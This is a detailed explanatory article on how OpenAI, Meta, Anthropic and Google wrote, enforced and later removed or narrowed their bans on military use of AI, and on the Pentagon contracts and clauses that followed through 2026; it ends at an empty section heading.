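# AI developers' bans on military use and their erosion since 2024

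## What the bans said and how they bound users

Several companies that build large AI models once banned military use of them or promised to stay out of weapons work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Meta put a similar ban in the licence for its Llama models. Anthropic barred customers from using its Claude models to design or operate weapons, and Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. All four have since removed or narrowed these restrictions, and defence contracts have followed, including some with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). The bans are a case study in self-governance because no law required them and the companies that wrote them were free to remove them.

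### Usage policies and pledges

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a developer's list of things that customers may not do with its models. The developer makes the list legally binding by writing it into its terms of service or, for a downloadable model, into the copyright licence, as Klyman explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 such policies. A model card, the technical description that developers publish with a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but it is not a contract. Technical safeguards, which include the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the filters and monitoring around it, govern what the model does rather than what the user does.

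A pledge is a public promise about what the company itself will build or sell. Customers don't agree to it, so they can't break it, and the company can withdraw it. Google made such a pledge in 2018. On the day of the announcement, its cloud division told customers that it would "not pursue certain types of government contracts", and Google added that it hoped they would respect the decision.

Google's pledge limited what Google would design, but the company's separate policy for users of its generative AI contained no explicit weapons clause when Klyman reviewed it in 2024. A usage policy restrains only customers who accept the standard terms, so the developer can still negotiate a private contract on other terms with an arms manufacturer. Klyman warned in a post on the same research that regulators and the public would then be judging by the published policy, while the company and its client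 knew the actual terms.

### Google's pledge and Project Maven

Google's promise came out of a dispute with its own staff. The company had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported months of internal debate over the work, and AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) described pressure from employees and others. Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, it published its principles. Associated Press' *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018) also noted this sequence.

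The document set out seven objectives for AI and four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" it. One was weapons and any other technology meant or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said this was not a general ban on military work and that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

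This wording may not have ruled out Maven itself. Software that labels objects in drone video is not a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how the labels are used. Google made that judgement itself. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) pointed out that Google was selling AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense while the principles were in force.

### The texts in 2023

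By the autumn of 2023 three other large developers had set their own restrictions through usage policies. OpenAI has since replaced its text, but *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) quoted the relevant lines before the change. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) is in the company's archive, and Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* is still online.

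| Developer and document | Who was bound | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Customers | "Activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" |
| Meta, Llama 2 policy | Anyone using the model | Activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" |
| Anthropic, acceptable use policy | Customers | Designing, marketing, helping to distribute or using weapons; for businesses, also "battlefield management applications" |
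| Google, AI principles of 2018 | Google itself | Weapons; surveillance that violates international norms; technology that contravenes international law and human rights; technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks |

In their bans, OpenAI and Meta named the military as a field of activity, whereas Anthropic named weapons and put battlefield management in a separate clause on covert tracking and surveillance. On a plain reading, an army payroll office that asked for help with spreadsheets would have broken OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's. However, OpenAI listed "military and warfare" under a heading about physical harm, so someone could argue that payroll harms nobody and falls outside the ban. Meta's clause had the same structure but also covered materials and activities subject to US arms export rules.

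Users are usually the first to interpret such a clause. Rivera and colleagues had language models from all three companies play the leaders of eight fictional nations in a wargame, with options up to and including nuclear attack. They checked the three companies' policies and concluded that the research did not seem to violate any of them, mostly because nobody would deploy the results. That seems a fair reading, and OpenAI and Anthropic had approved the work under their research access programmes. But the paper also describes all three companies as categorically prohibiting military applications, and Anthropic's text did not go that far.

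### How common the clauses were

Klyman's study gives the best picture of the rest of the industry's policies at the time. For each of 30 developers, Klyman looked for use restrictions first in the terms of service, then in the licence of the developer's main model, then in any document that either of these made binding. Klyman read these line by line and identified 127 distinct categories of prohibited use, then gave each developer a 1 for every category its policy explicitly mentioned and a 0 for the rest.

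Only seven of the 30 developers in Klyman's data had an explicit weapons clause: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Misinformation was prohibited by 26, and harassment or abuse by 26. A policy can have a weapons clause without banning military use, and OpenAI had already dropped its military ban by April 2024, when Klyman last updated the data.

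The other 23 developers did not necessarily welcome weapons work. All 30 policies prohibited unlawful uses, which covers a good deal but does little to restrict armed forces, because much of what they do is lawful. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, made this point about weapons development and warfare in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). A military ban therefore adds restrictions only where it prohibits uses that the law allows.

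Klyman could find very little about enforcement. In a 2023 transparency index of ten leading developers, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification when they did so. In a May 2024 follow-up, 10 of 14 developers disclosed at least some high-level details, but these described enforcement procedures. Google disclosed that it had never taken an enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suggests that some firms may publish policies for public relations, since a policy costs nothing if the company does not invest in enforcing it. Because developers disclosed so little, outsiders could not check whether any of them had ever cut off a customer for military use.

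### From acceptance to enforcement

Customers usually reach a model through the developer's own website or programming interface. In that case the ban takes effect in stages, starting with acceptance of the terms. Under Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), anyone who used the service agreed to be bound by the terms and acknowledged the usage policy, without having to sign anything.

The developer then has to notice a breach. OpenAI once required developers to register their applications, but dropped this in November 2022 in favour of "a combination of automated and manual methods" of monitoring, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023). This moved the check from before an application's launch to after it, so detection depended on what the company could see in the traffic. Military use can be hard to recognise there, because a request to tidy up a supply schedule for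 shells looks much like one for printer paper.

A company that finds a breach can escalate its response. OpenAI's policy allowed it to ask the user to make changes, and to suspend or terminate the account after "repeated or serious violations". Anthropic reserved the right to warn the user, adjust the product's safety settings or suspend access. A company can also sue for breach of the terms or the licence. Klyman noted in 2024 that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing the standard "responsible AI" licences, which many developers of downloadable models use.

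Developers also use technical safeguards, which can block a request without anyone having to detect a breach. But Klyman cites a series of experiments in which users bypassed these safeguards with adversarial prompts or removed them by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples).

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The first person to get the model from its developer can still be required to accept a usage policy. Meta, for example, asks for contact details before providing Llama 2, and its licence incorporates the usage policy by reference. After that, the developer can see almost nothing of how the model is used, because it runs on the user's own machines, and there is no account to suspend. Meta's policy asks the public to report violations, which suggests it has few other ways to detect them. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on the sharing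 site Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 licence.

Enforcement in court is doubtful too. These licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model parameters at all. Klyman also reports an argument that a developer cannot sue people who receive the model further down the chain, while those who passed it on have no duty to enforce the terms. Klyman still expects private companies to comply with the clause because their lawyers dislike the risk. That probably held for many defence contractors, but a foreign army has much less to fear from a lawsuit by Meta.

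Many customers use a model through a cloud company or other reseller that has its own terms. These customers may never have agreed to the developer's rules, so the rules may not bind them. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built the tools to enforce each developer's policy separately.

This appears to have happened with OpenAI and the Pentagon. WIRED's *OpenAI Had Banned Military Use* reported in March 2026 that some OpenAI employees had discovered in 2023 that the Pentagon was already experimenting with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's version of the models. Some were uneasy about it, and others did not know whether the company's ban applied to Microsoft. Microsoft confirmed that the service was available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms, according to Gizmodo's account of the story. Materials from a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023 included a Microsoft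 presentation on how the department could use OpenAI's tools, according to an Intercept report republished by Progressive Hub. OpenAI's ban was in force throughout this period. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now addresses this gap on paper by expressly covering customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers.

Violations are hard to detect on a classified network because only people with the right clearance may see what passes over it, so a developer's ordinary monitoring staff cannot read the prompts. The developer can learn only what the customer agrees to share, for instance by giving access to some of the developer's cleared employees. Otherwise it must rely on safeguards built in before delivery. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network and said it had built such safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends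 Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). Suspending a customer's access is also harder if the government's contract contains terms that replace the usage policy.

### Rules that the company controls

Even when a ban works as intended, the company controls every stage of it. The company writes the rule, interprets it, decides whether to act on a breach and can delete the rule at any time. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, a customer who loses access to ChatGPT can appeal to OpenAI itself.

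Much depended on how a ban was interpreted. In the spring of 2023, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and intelligence services, told a conference that he expected technology like ChatGPT to help the agency's analysts. OpenAI's policy seemed to forbid this use. When The Intercept asked how the company would enforce its policy in this case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further, and no outside body could have made OpenAI answer. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took this as proof of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

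Governments have mostly asked developers to disclose their usage policies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell regulators, and the firms that build on those models, which usage policies apply. In voluntary commitments to the White House, leading companies agreed to report appropriate and inappropriate uses publicly. Klyman notes that neither the Act nor the commitments require a company to enforce its policy or to prohibit any particular use. China does require developers to prohibit a list of risks, but Klyman's examples concern matters such as subversion of the state and false information.

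The bans still have some value. Most corporate users follow clear rules whether or not anyone is checking, and a published rule gives staff and journalists something to hold the company to. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, called ethics guidelines "hostages to fortune", meaning statements that may later cause trouble for the company that makes them. In 2018, staff pressure helped to sway Google. But such pressure works through reputation, and Klyman argues that developers choose their prohibitions largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. If so, a company will keep a military ban only while it believes military work would embarrass it.

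Developers can easily withdraw a ban. OpenAI warned users in 2023 that its policies might change, and the changelog in its *Usage Policies* (2025) lists three revisions between January 2024 and October 2025. The entry for 10 January 2024, when OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare", describes the new text as "clearer", with "more service-specific guidance", and does not mention the military.

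## How OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google removed or narrowed their bans

A developer that wants to work with armed forces can delete its ban for everyone, or keep the ban and exempt chosen customers. OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024, and Google did the same in February 2025. Anthropic and Meta kept their usage policies but granted exemptions, Anthropic in June 2024 and Meta in November 2024. Outsiders can spot a deletion by comparing two versions of a web page, but they can rarely read an exemption, because its terms are usually in a private contract. An exemption does at least require the company to decide about each customer, which is no longer necessary once the ban is deleted.

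### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced its ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It now told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. This slightly widened the weapons rule, which now covered use as well as development, but the page no longer mentioned military activity in general. OpenAI did not announce the change, and The Intercept reported it the same week.

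The deletion allowed any military work that involves no weapon and injures nobody directly. The Intercept gave the examples of writing code and processing procurement orders, and it found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested US military personnel were already using it for paperwork.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the update. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply", because everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, only that it applied to the military as to anyone else. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix wrote that the update was meant to provide clarity and "the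 ability to have these discussions".

The DARPA project, which OpenAI itself cited, explains the change much better than clarity does, because the old words seemed to rule out work that the company wanted to do. Clarity explains part of it. OpenAI rewrote the whole page, and the old clause left doubt about whether it covered harmless military work such as defensive security software. But the new text did not settle that doubt, or Felix could have answered the question about military use. A wish for a shorter page also doesn't explain why OpenAI kept one of two neighbouring examples and dropped the other.

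OpenAI could have permitted that work more clearly by adding a sentence about defensive cybersecurity or by requiring military customers to get permission. It eventually took the second approach, and by October 2025 its policy barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval".

The researchers The Intercept consulted in January 2024 objected to the change for different reasons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the narrower word "weapons" left OpenAI free to support the command and control systems around a weapon, and called it disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued that language models were biased and inaccurate enough to make military operations less precise and kill more civilians. Khlaaf had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers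 that flagged the risk of military use, so the company knew of the concern. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the new language vague and found the timing notable, given the use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

Khlaaf's objection depends on how often models make mistakes, so it weakens as the models improve. Suchman's objection applies even to a perfectly accurate model, because a model that plans a strike is part of the strike, whatever the policy says about weapons. Felix's assurance that the military may not use OpenAI's technology to develop weapons or injure people doesn't answer this objection, because the dispute is over how closely a use must be connected to a weapon before the rule applies.

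### What OpenAI forbids now

OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons, and any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use that the company has not approved. For ordinary customers, this is stricter than the January 2024 text, which let an army clerk draft a memo without permission. However, OpenAI now uses exemptions too. It may grant named partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" case by case, and the policy does not rule out exceptions to the weapons ban.

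A separate document sets out what approved partners may do. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support three kinds of government use:

- mass domestic surveillance, meaning large-scale monitoring by a government of people within its own jurisdiction
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without "appropriate human judgment and accountability"
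- uses that evade the law, oversight or accountability.

The document states that it does not categorically exclude offensive military operations or targeting. Systems that automate large parts of targeting get "heightened scrutiny". A person does not have to approve each action, since it can be enough for people to make informed decisions in advance about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints on the system. As written, this leaves room for some autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The document is far from a ban on military use, and on this point it is even more permissive than the weapons rule that OpenAI still publishes for everyone else.

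OpenAI justifies the change by arguing that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private companies, should decide how governments use AI. The argument has some merit, since nobody elected OpenAI. But the company has not really handed over the decision, because it still reserves the right to turn a government down. Instead, it has moved its own limits closer to what a government would accept.

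### Google drops its list

In 2018 Google pledged not to design or deploy four kinds of AI. It dropped that list on 4 February 2025, when it replaced its principles with three headings: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together".

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons in a post that day, *Responsible AI* (2025). They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7 and other bodies had since published common standards. Countries were competing for leadership in AI, they wrote, and "democracies should lead in AI development". Companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post does not mention that Google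 had dropped the weapons pledge. Bicheno pointed out the omission the next day in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* (2025). Google added only a line to the page with the 2018 text, saying that it had "made updates".

Two of the four entries remain in a softer form. The 2025 post keeps the weighing of benefits against risks. Google had previously ruled out technology that contravenes international law and human rights, and now says its work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both. The post has no equivalent of the entries on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms.

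The argument about democracies doesn't quite justify deleting the list. The 2018 pledge already allowed a good deal of military work, so Google could support the national security of democracies without changing it. Google needed to delete the list only if democracies needed its help with weapons or the kinds of surveillance it had ruled out, and it didn't argue in its post that they did. The new principles also don't limit such work to democracies.

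A better defence would be that the list was too crude. Project Maven had shown how hard it is to say whether software "directly" facilitates injury, and a case-by-case assessment can consider more of the facts. Google hints at this defence in the post when it says it will consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology, although the 2018 principles included much the same test alongside the list. But if Google relies on the assessment alone, outsiders can no longer check the result. An employee or a journalist could compare a contract with the list's wording on "weapons", whereas Google now weighs benefits and risks in private.

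Google had called the 2018 principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, but in the same document it promised a "willingness to adapt" as it learned. Google's current *AI Principles* call for "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with social responsibility, international law and human rights. In February 2026, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) said that the company was applying these principles to its products and research. For limits on customers, the 2025 post referred to Google's product policies and gave illegal use as its example of what they prohibit. Google's usage policy for generative AI had no explicit weapons clause in 2024, so the pledge may have been the only public text where the company ruled out weapons.

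### Anthropic's exemptions for intelligence work

Anthropic made narrower changes. In June 2024 it announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. It had also written "contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* says these exceptions allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence for purposes such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military activities.

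The company still barred the exempted agencies from uses including the design or use of weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It limited the exemptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, the tier of its own risk scale that covered all its models at the time, so extending them to a more dangerous model would have required a new decision.

Anthropic's reason was that governments have unusual missions and legal powers, so a contract written for ordinary customers doesn't suit them. This is plausible for intelligence work. Anthropic had never banned the military as such, and the main obstacle was probably its rules against tracking people without their consent, which intelligence agencies lawfully do as a large part of their work. Anthropic's announcement presented early warning as "opening a window for diplomacy", but the same analysis of a troop movement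 could help someone attack the troops. Suchman's objection to OpenAI's wording applies here too, though less strongly.

The published rule has since become much more open-ended. Anthropic's current policy allows contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. In 2024, Anthropic's announcement gave readers a rough idea of what an exempted agency might do, but the current policy lists no permitted purposes and does not specify which prohibitions are non-negotiable. The two limits that Anthropic refused to give up in 2026, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, became known through its dispute with the Pentagon.

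For everyone else, the weapons rule now also covers testing and modifying weapons, mounting them on drones, and writing or running software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The policy still forbids battlefield management. It does not categorically bar any industry, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude to run its payroll, but not to develop missiles.

### Meta's exemption for the United States and its allies

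On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that it was making its Llama models available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to private companies supporting their work. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed 14 partners. They included the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, three other defence contractors (Palantir, Leidos and Scale AI) and three consultancies (Deloitte, Booz Allen and Accenture Federal Services). The other six were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Snowflake and Databricks.

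Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to generate code and analyse data. Scale AI's work was closer to combat, adapting Llama for national security teams, for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that a worldwide standard for open-source AI would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that an American standard would be better for democracies than a Chinese one. Fortune (2024) described this as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one, which served the company's commercial interests as well as the country's. Clegg did not mention that Llama's usage policy banned military use. Unlike Anthropic five months earlier, he also did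 not list the uses that would stay forbidden to the exempted customers. He wrote that the countries deploying AI were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully.

Meta, whose rule had once treated all armies alike, then extended access to Llama to US allies. In late 2024 it added Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. On 23 September 2025 (Galvin 2025, Euronews), it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, said that Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

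### ChatBIT and the limits of an open-weight ban

On 1 November 2024, three days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama 2. Six people from three institutions had described it in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy.

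Llama 2's licence did prohibit military use throughout, but that made no practical difference. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model unless someone sends it the data or publishes it. Klyman reports that the safety training Meta described for Llama 2 was meant to reduce other risks, such as terrorism, hateful content and unqualified medical advice. In this case the researchers revealed their use of the model in their own paper, but a developer can't count on that.

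ChatBIT shows that a foreign military institute could ignore the ban, but it is weaker evidence that the institute gained much by doing so. The paper did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Llama 2 was already more than a year old and well behind the best models.

Meta probably granted the exemption before the Reuters story appeared, although its announcement followed so closely that it can look like a response. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* (2024) put the two events side by side in its headline. But Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its systems, and Meta could hardly have lined up 14 partners over a weekend. Clegg also wrote that he was pleased to "confirm" the arrangement, which suggests that it existed before his post. The Reuters story may still have affected when Meta publicised it. Clegg warned about Chinese competition in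 the post but did not mention ChatBIT, and no public evidence settles the question.

Whatever the timing, ChatBIT helps the case for Meta's exemption, because Lockheed Martin was more likely to obey the ban than researchers in Beijing were. Kaplan recommends Llama to governments because they can download it, train it on secret data and run it in the field without sending anything to an outside company. Those same features prevent Meta from controlling ChatBIT or checking how its exempted customers use Llama, so any limit on those customers depends on their own restraint and their governments' laws.

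### The terms on Meta's current models

Meta has kept the ban in Llama's rules. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a model released five months after the exemption, uses the same words. On paper, armies outside the exempted group are still banned, but a government agency or contractor whose use is prohibited can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

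Llama is no longer Meta's main line of models, though. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from its newer Muse family, under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how the software is used. The model card, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, is not a contract. It lists uses that break the licence or the law, including trade law, as out of scope, but does not mention the military. It also refers to a usage policy but leaves the link blank.

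Meta keeps more control over the Muse models that it hosts. Customers who use them through its programming interface must accept a separate acceptable use policy, and Meta may keep their inputs and outputs to detect violations, according to a copy of the August 2026 terms on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. These terms don't apply to anyone who downloads Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. That licence does not ban military use, so Meta had no ban to delete or grant exemptions from. The researchers behind ChatBIT broke Meta's terms when they built on Llama 2, but if they built on Muse Glimmer today, its licence would give Meta no grounds to object to the military purpose.

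## The defence contracts that followed and the limits written into them

The companies made defence deals soon after they changed their rules. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, inside Palantir's software and on Amazon's cloud for secret data. In December OpenAI and the arms maker Anduril announced joint work on defences against drones, while OpenAI's usage policy still barred customers from developing or using weapons. In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced a plan for headsets that show soldiers battlefield information. None of the companies publicly disclosed what these deals were worth.

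In July 2025 the Pentagon began buying directly from the developers on a larger scale. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

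### What the released contracts show

Such awards are hard for outsiders to follow because the Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements". These fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and, as the journalist Jack Poulson explains, do not have to appear on the government's public spending website. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the four awards.

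*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting", and each contract provided for a two-way exchange of information with the Pentagon. The companies also had to forecast the risks of their own future models, according to an extract from the article on the AI Now Institute's website. Heidy Khlaaf, now the institute's chief scientist, called this a conflict of interest. Khlaaf is right, but the developers know most about their next models, so the Pentagon has good reason to want their forecasts alongside independent ones.

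The government redacted much of the contracts' text, and by September 2026 the only classified-network contract it had released was OpenAI's. Litigation has revealed some of Anthropic's terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations by January 2026. In June 2024 Anthropic still barred exempted agencies from "malicious cyber operations", so its exemptions had probably widened. The prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. The court described them as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

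### The "any lawful use" term

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to stop accepting limits of this kind. His AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wanted the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

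The term works because a negotiated contract can override a supplier's standard conditions. If a usage policy prohibits both fraud and battlefield targeting, the government still may not use the model for fraud, which is illegal, but it may use it for targeting where that is lawful. The term therefore removes exactly those restrictions that go further than the law. The developer also no longer interprets the rules. Pentagon lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a developer that disagrees has to argue about the law rather than its own policy.

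### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI accepted this standard and tried to add limits to it. It reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the administration excluded Anthropic for refusing the standard. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The company also published extracts from the contract, and on 2 March it added two sentences it had negotiated after heavy criticism.

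| Contract language | What it adds to existing law and policy |
|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols | No clear limit; the extracts do not define the protocols |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Nothing |
| No other high-stakes decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | Nothing |
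| Rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | Nothing, unless the Pentagon later relaxes its testing rule |
| Compliance with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives when handling private information | Nothing |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Very little, since almost any constraint would satisfy it |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the military's role in policing) and other laws permit | Nothing |
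| 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", "consistent with applicable laws" | Possibly something, depending on how far the reference to the law qualifies it |
| 2 March: no "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with bought personal data | A separate limit on something the government considers lawful |

A clause that repeats the law still has some use, because it makes an illegal act a breach of contract as well. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. But OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach.

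OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, but it published no such clause. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said he did not believe the contract contained one. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, also said that a real restriction on the NSA would be in the contract.

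### Directive 3000.09 and later changes in the law

OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons relies heavily on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive's central rule, which Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted in a letter to Hegseth, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

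The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Warren pointed out that no law does either. It also does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander may exercise judgment before launch, as OpenAI's principles allow.

OpenAI claims its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the terms. The published extracts support this only for testing, where the contract cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control is undated and applies where policy "requires human control", which most naturally means the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model. References to "applicable" laws and directives are most naturally read the same way. The contract also cites the "FISA Act of 1978", which governs foreign intelligence surveillance, but the year only identifies the statute, which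 Congress has amended many times. An unpublished clause may fix all these rules as they stood in February 2026. If so, OpenAI could settle the question by publishing it.

The question matters because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives without Congress. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and he made no exception for Directive 3000.09. Even if OpenAI's contract does preserve the 2023 version of that directive, it already allows some autonomous weapons.

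### A drone and a data set

The published wording probably permits OpenAI's model to direct a drone that picks its own targets, although OpenAI's red line rules this out. No US law forbids such a weapon, so the general permission covers it. The next clause bars the model from directing the drone, but it applies only where existing rules require human control, and the Pentagon could argue that the commander had already exercised the necessary judgment by setting the area and the type of target. The testing rule might delay the drone but would not prohibit it.

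OpenAI answers that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the contract covers only models in the cloud. The cloud restriction is a serious obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. In Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher added that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. But cloud-only deployment does not prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets from surveillance images and sending them to drones that have a connection.

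The contract's limits are stronger on purchased location data, because of the March additions. Phone apps collect their users' locations, brokers sell the records, and government agencies buy them without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency did this with Americans' data and told Congress that its lawyers had approved, The Intercept reported. The February clauses would have done little to stop an agency from feeding such records to OpenAI's model, because they required only compliance with laws that the agency believed it was already obeying. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, wrongly said in public that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

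The March wording bars an analyst from using the model to follow a particular American with bought data. It less clearly bars searching a purchased data set for a foreign suspect's contacts and sweeping in thousands of Americans. Intelligence agencies call this "incidental collection", and the Pentagon could say that it was neither "intentional" nor "deliberate". Carson also doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling files on private citizens from commercial databases as "surveillance", which the extracts do not define. In intelligence law, "U.S. persons" are mainly citizens and permanent residents, so the clause may not protect a foreign student in Boston.

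### OpenAI's technical safeguards

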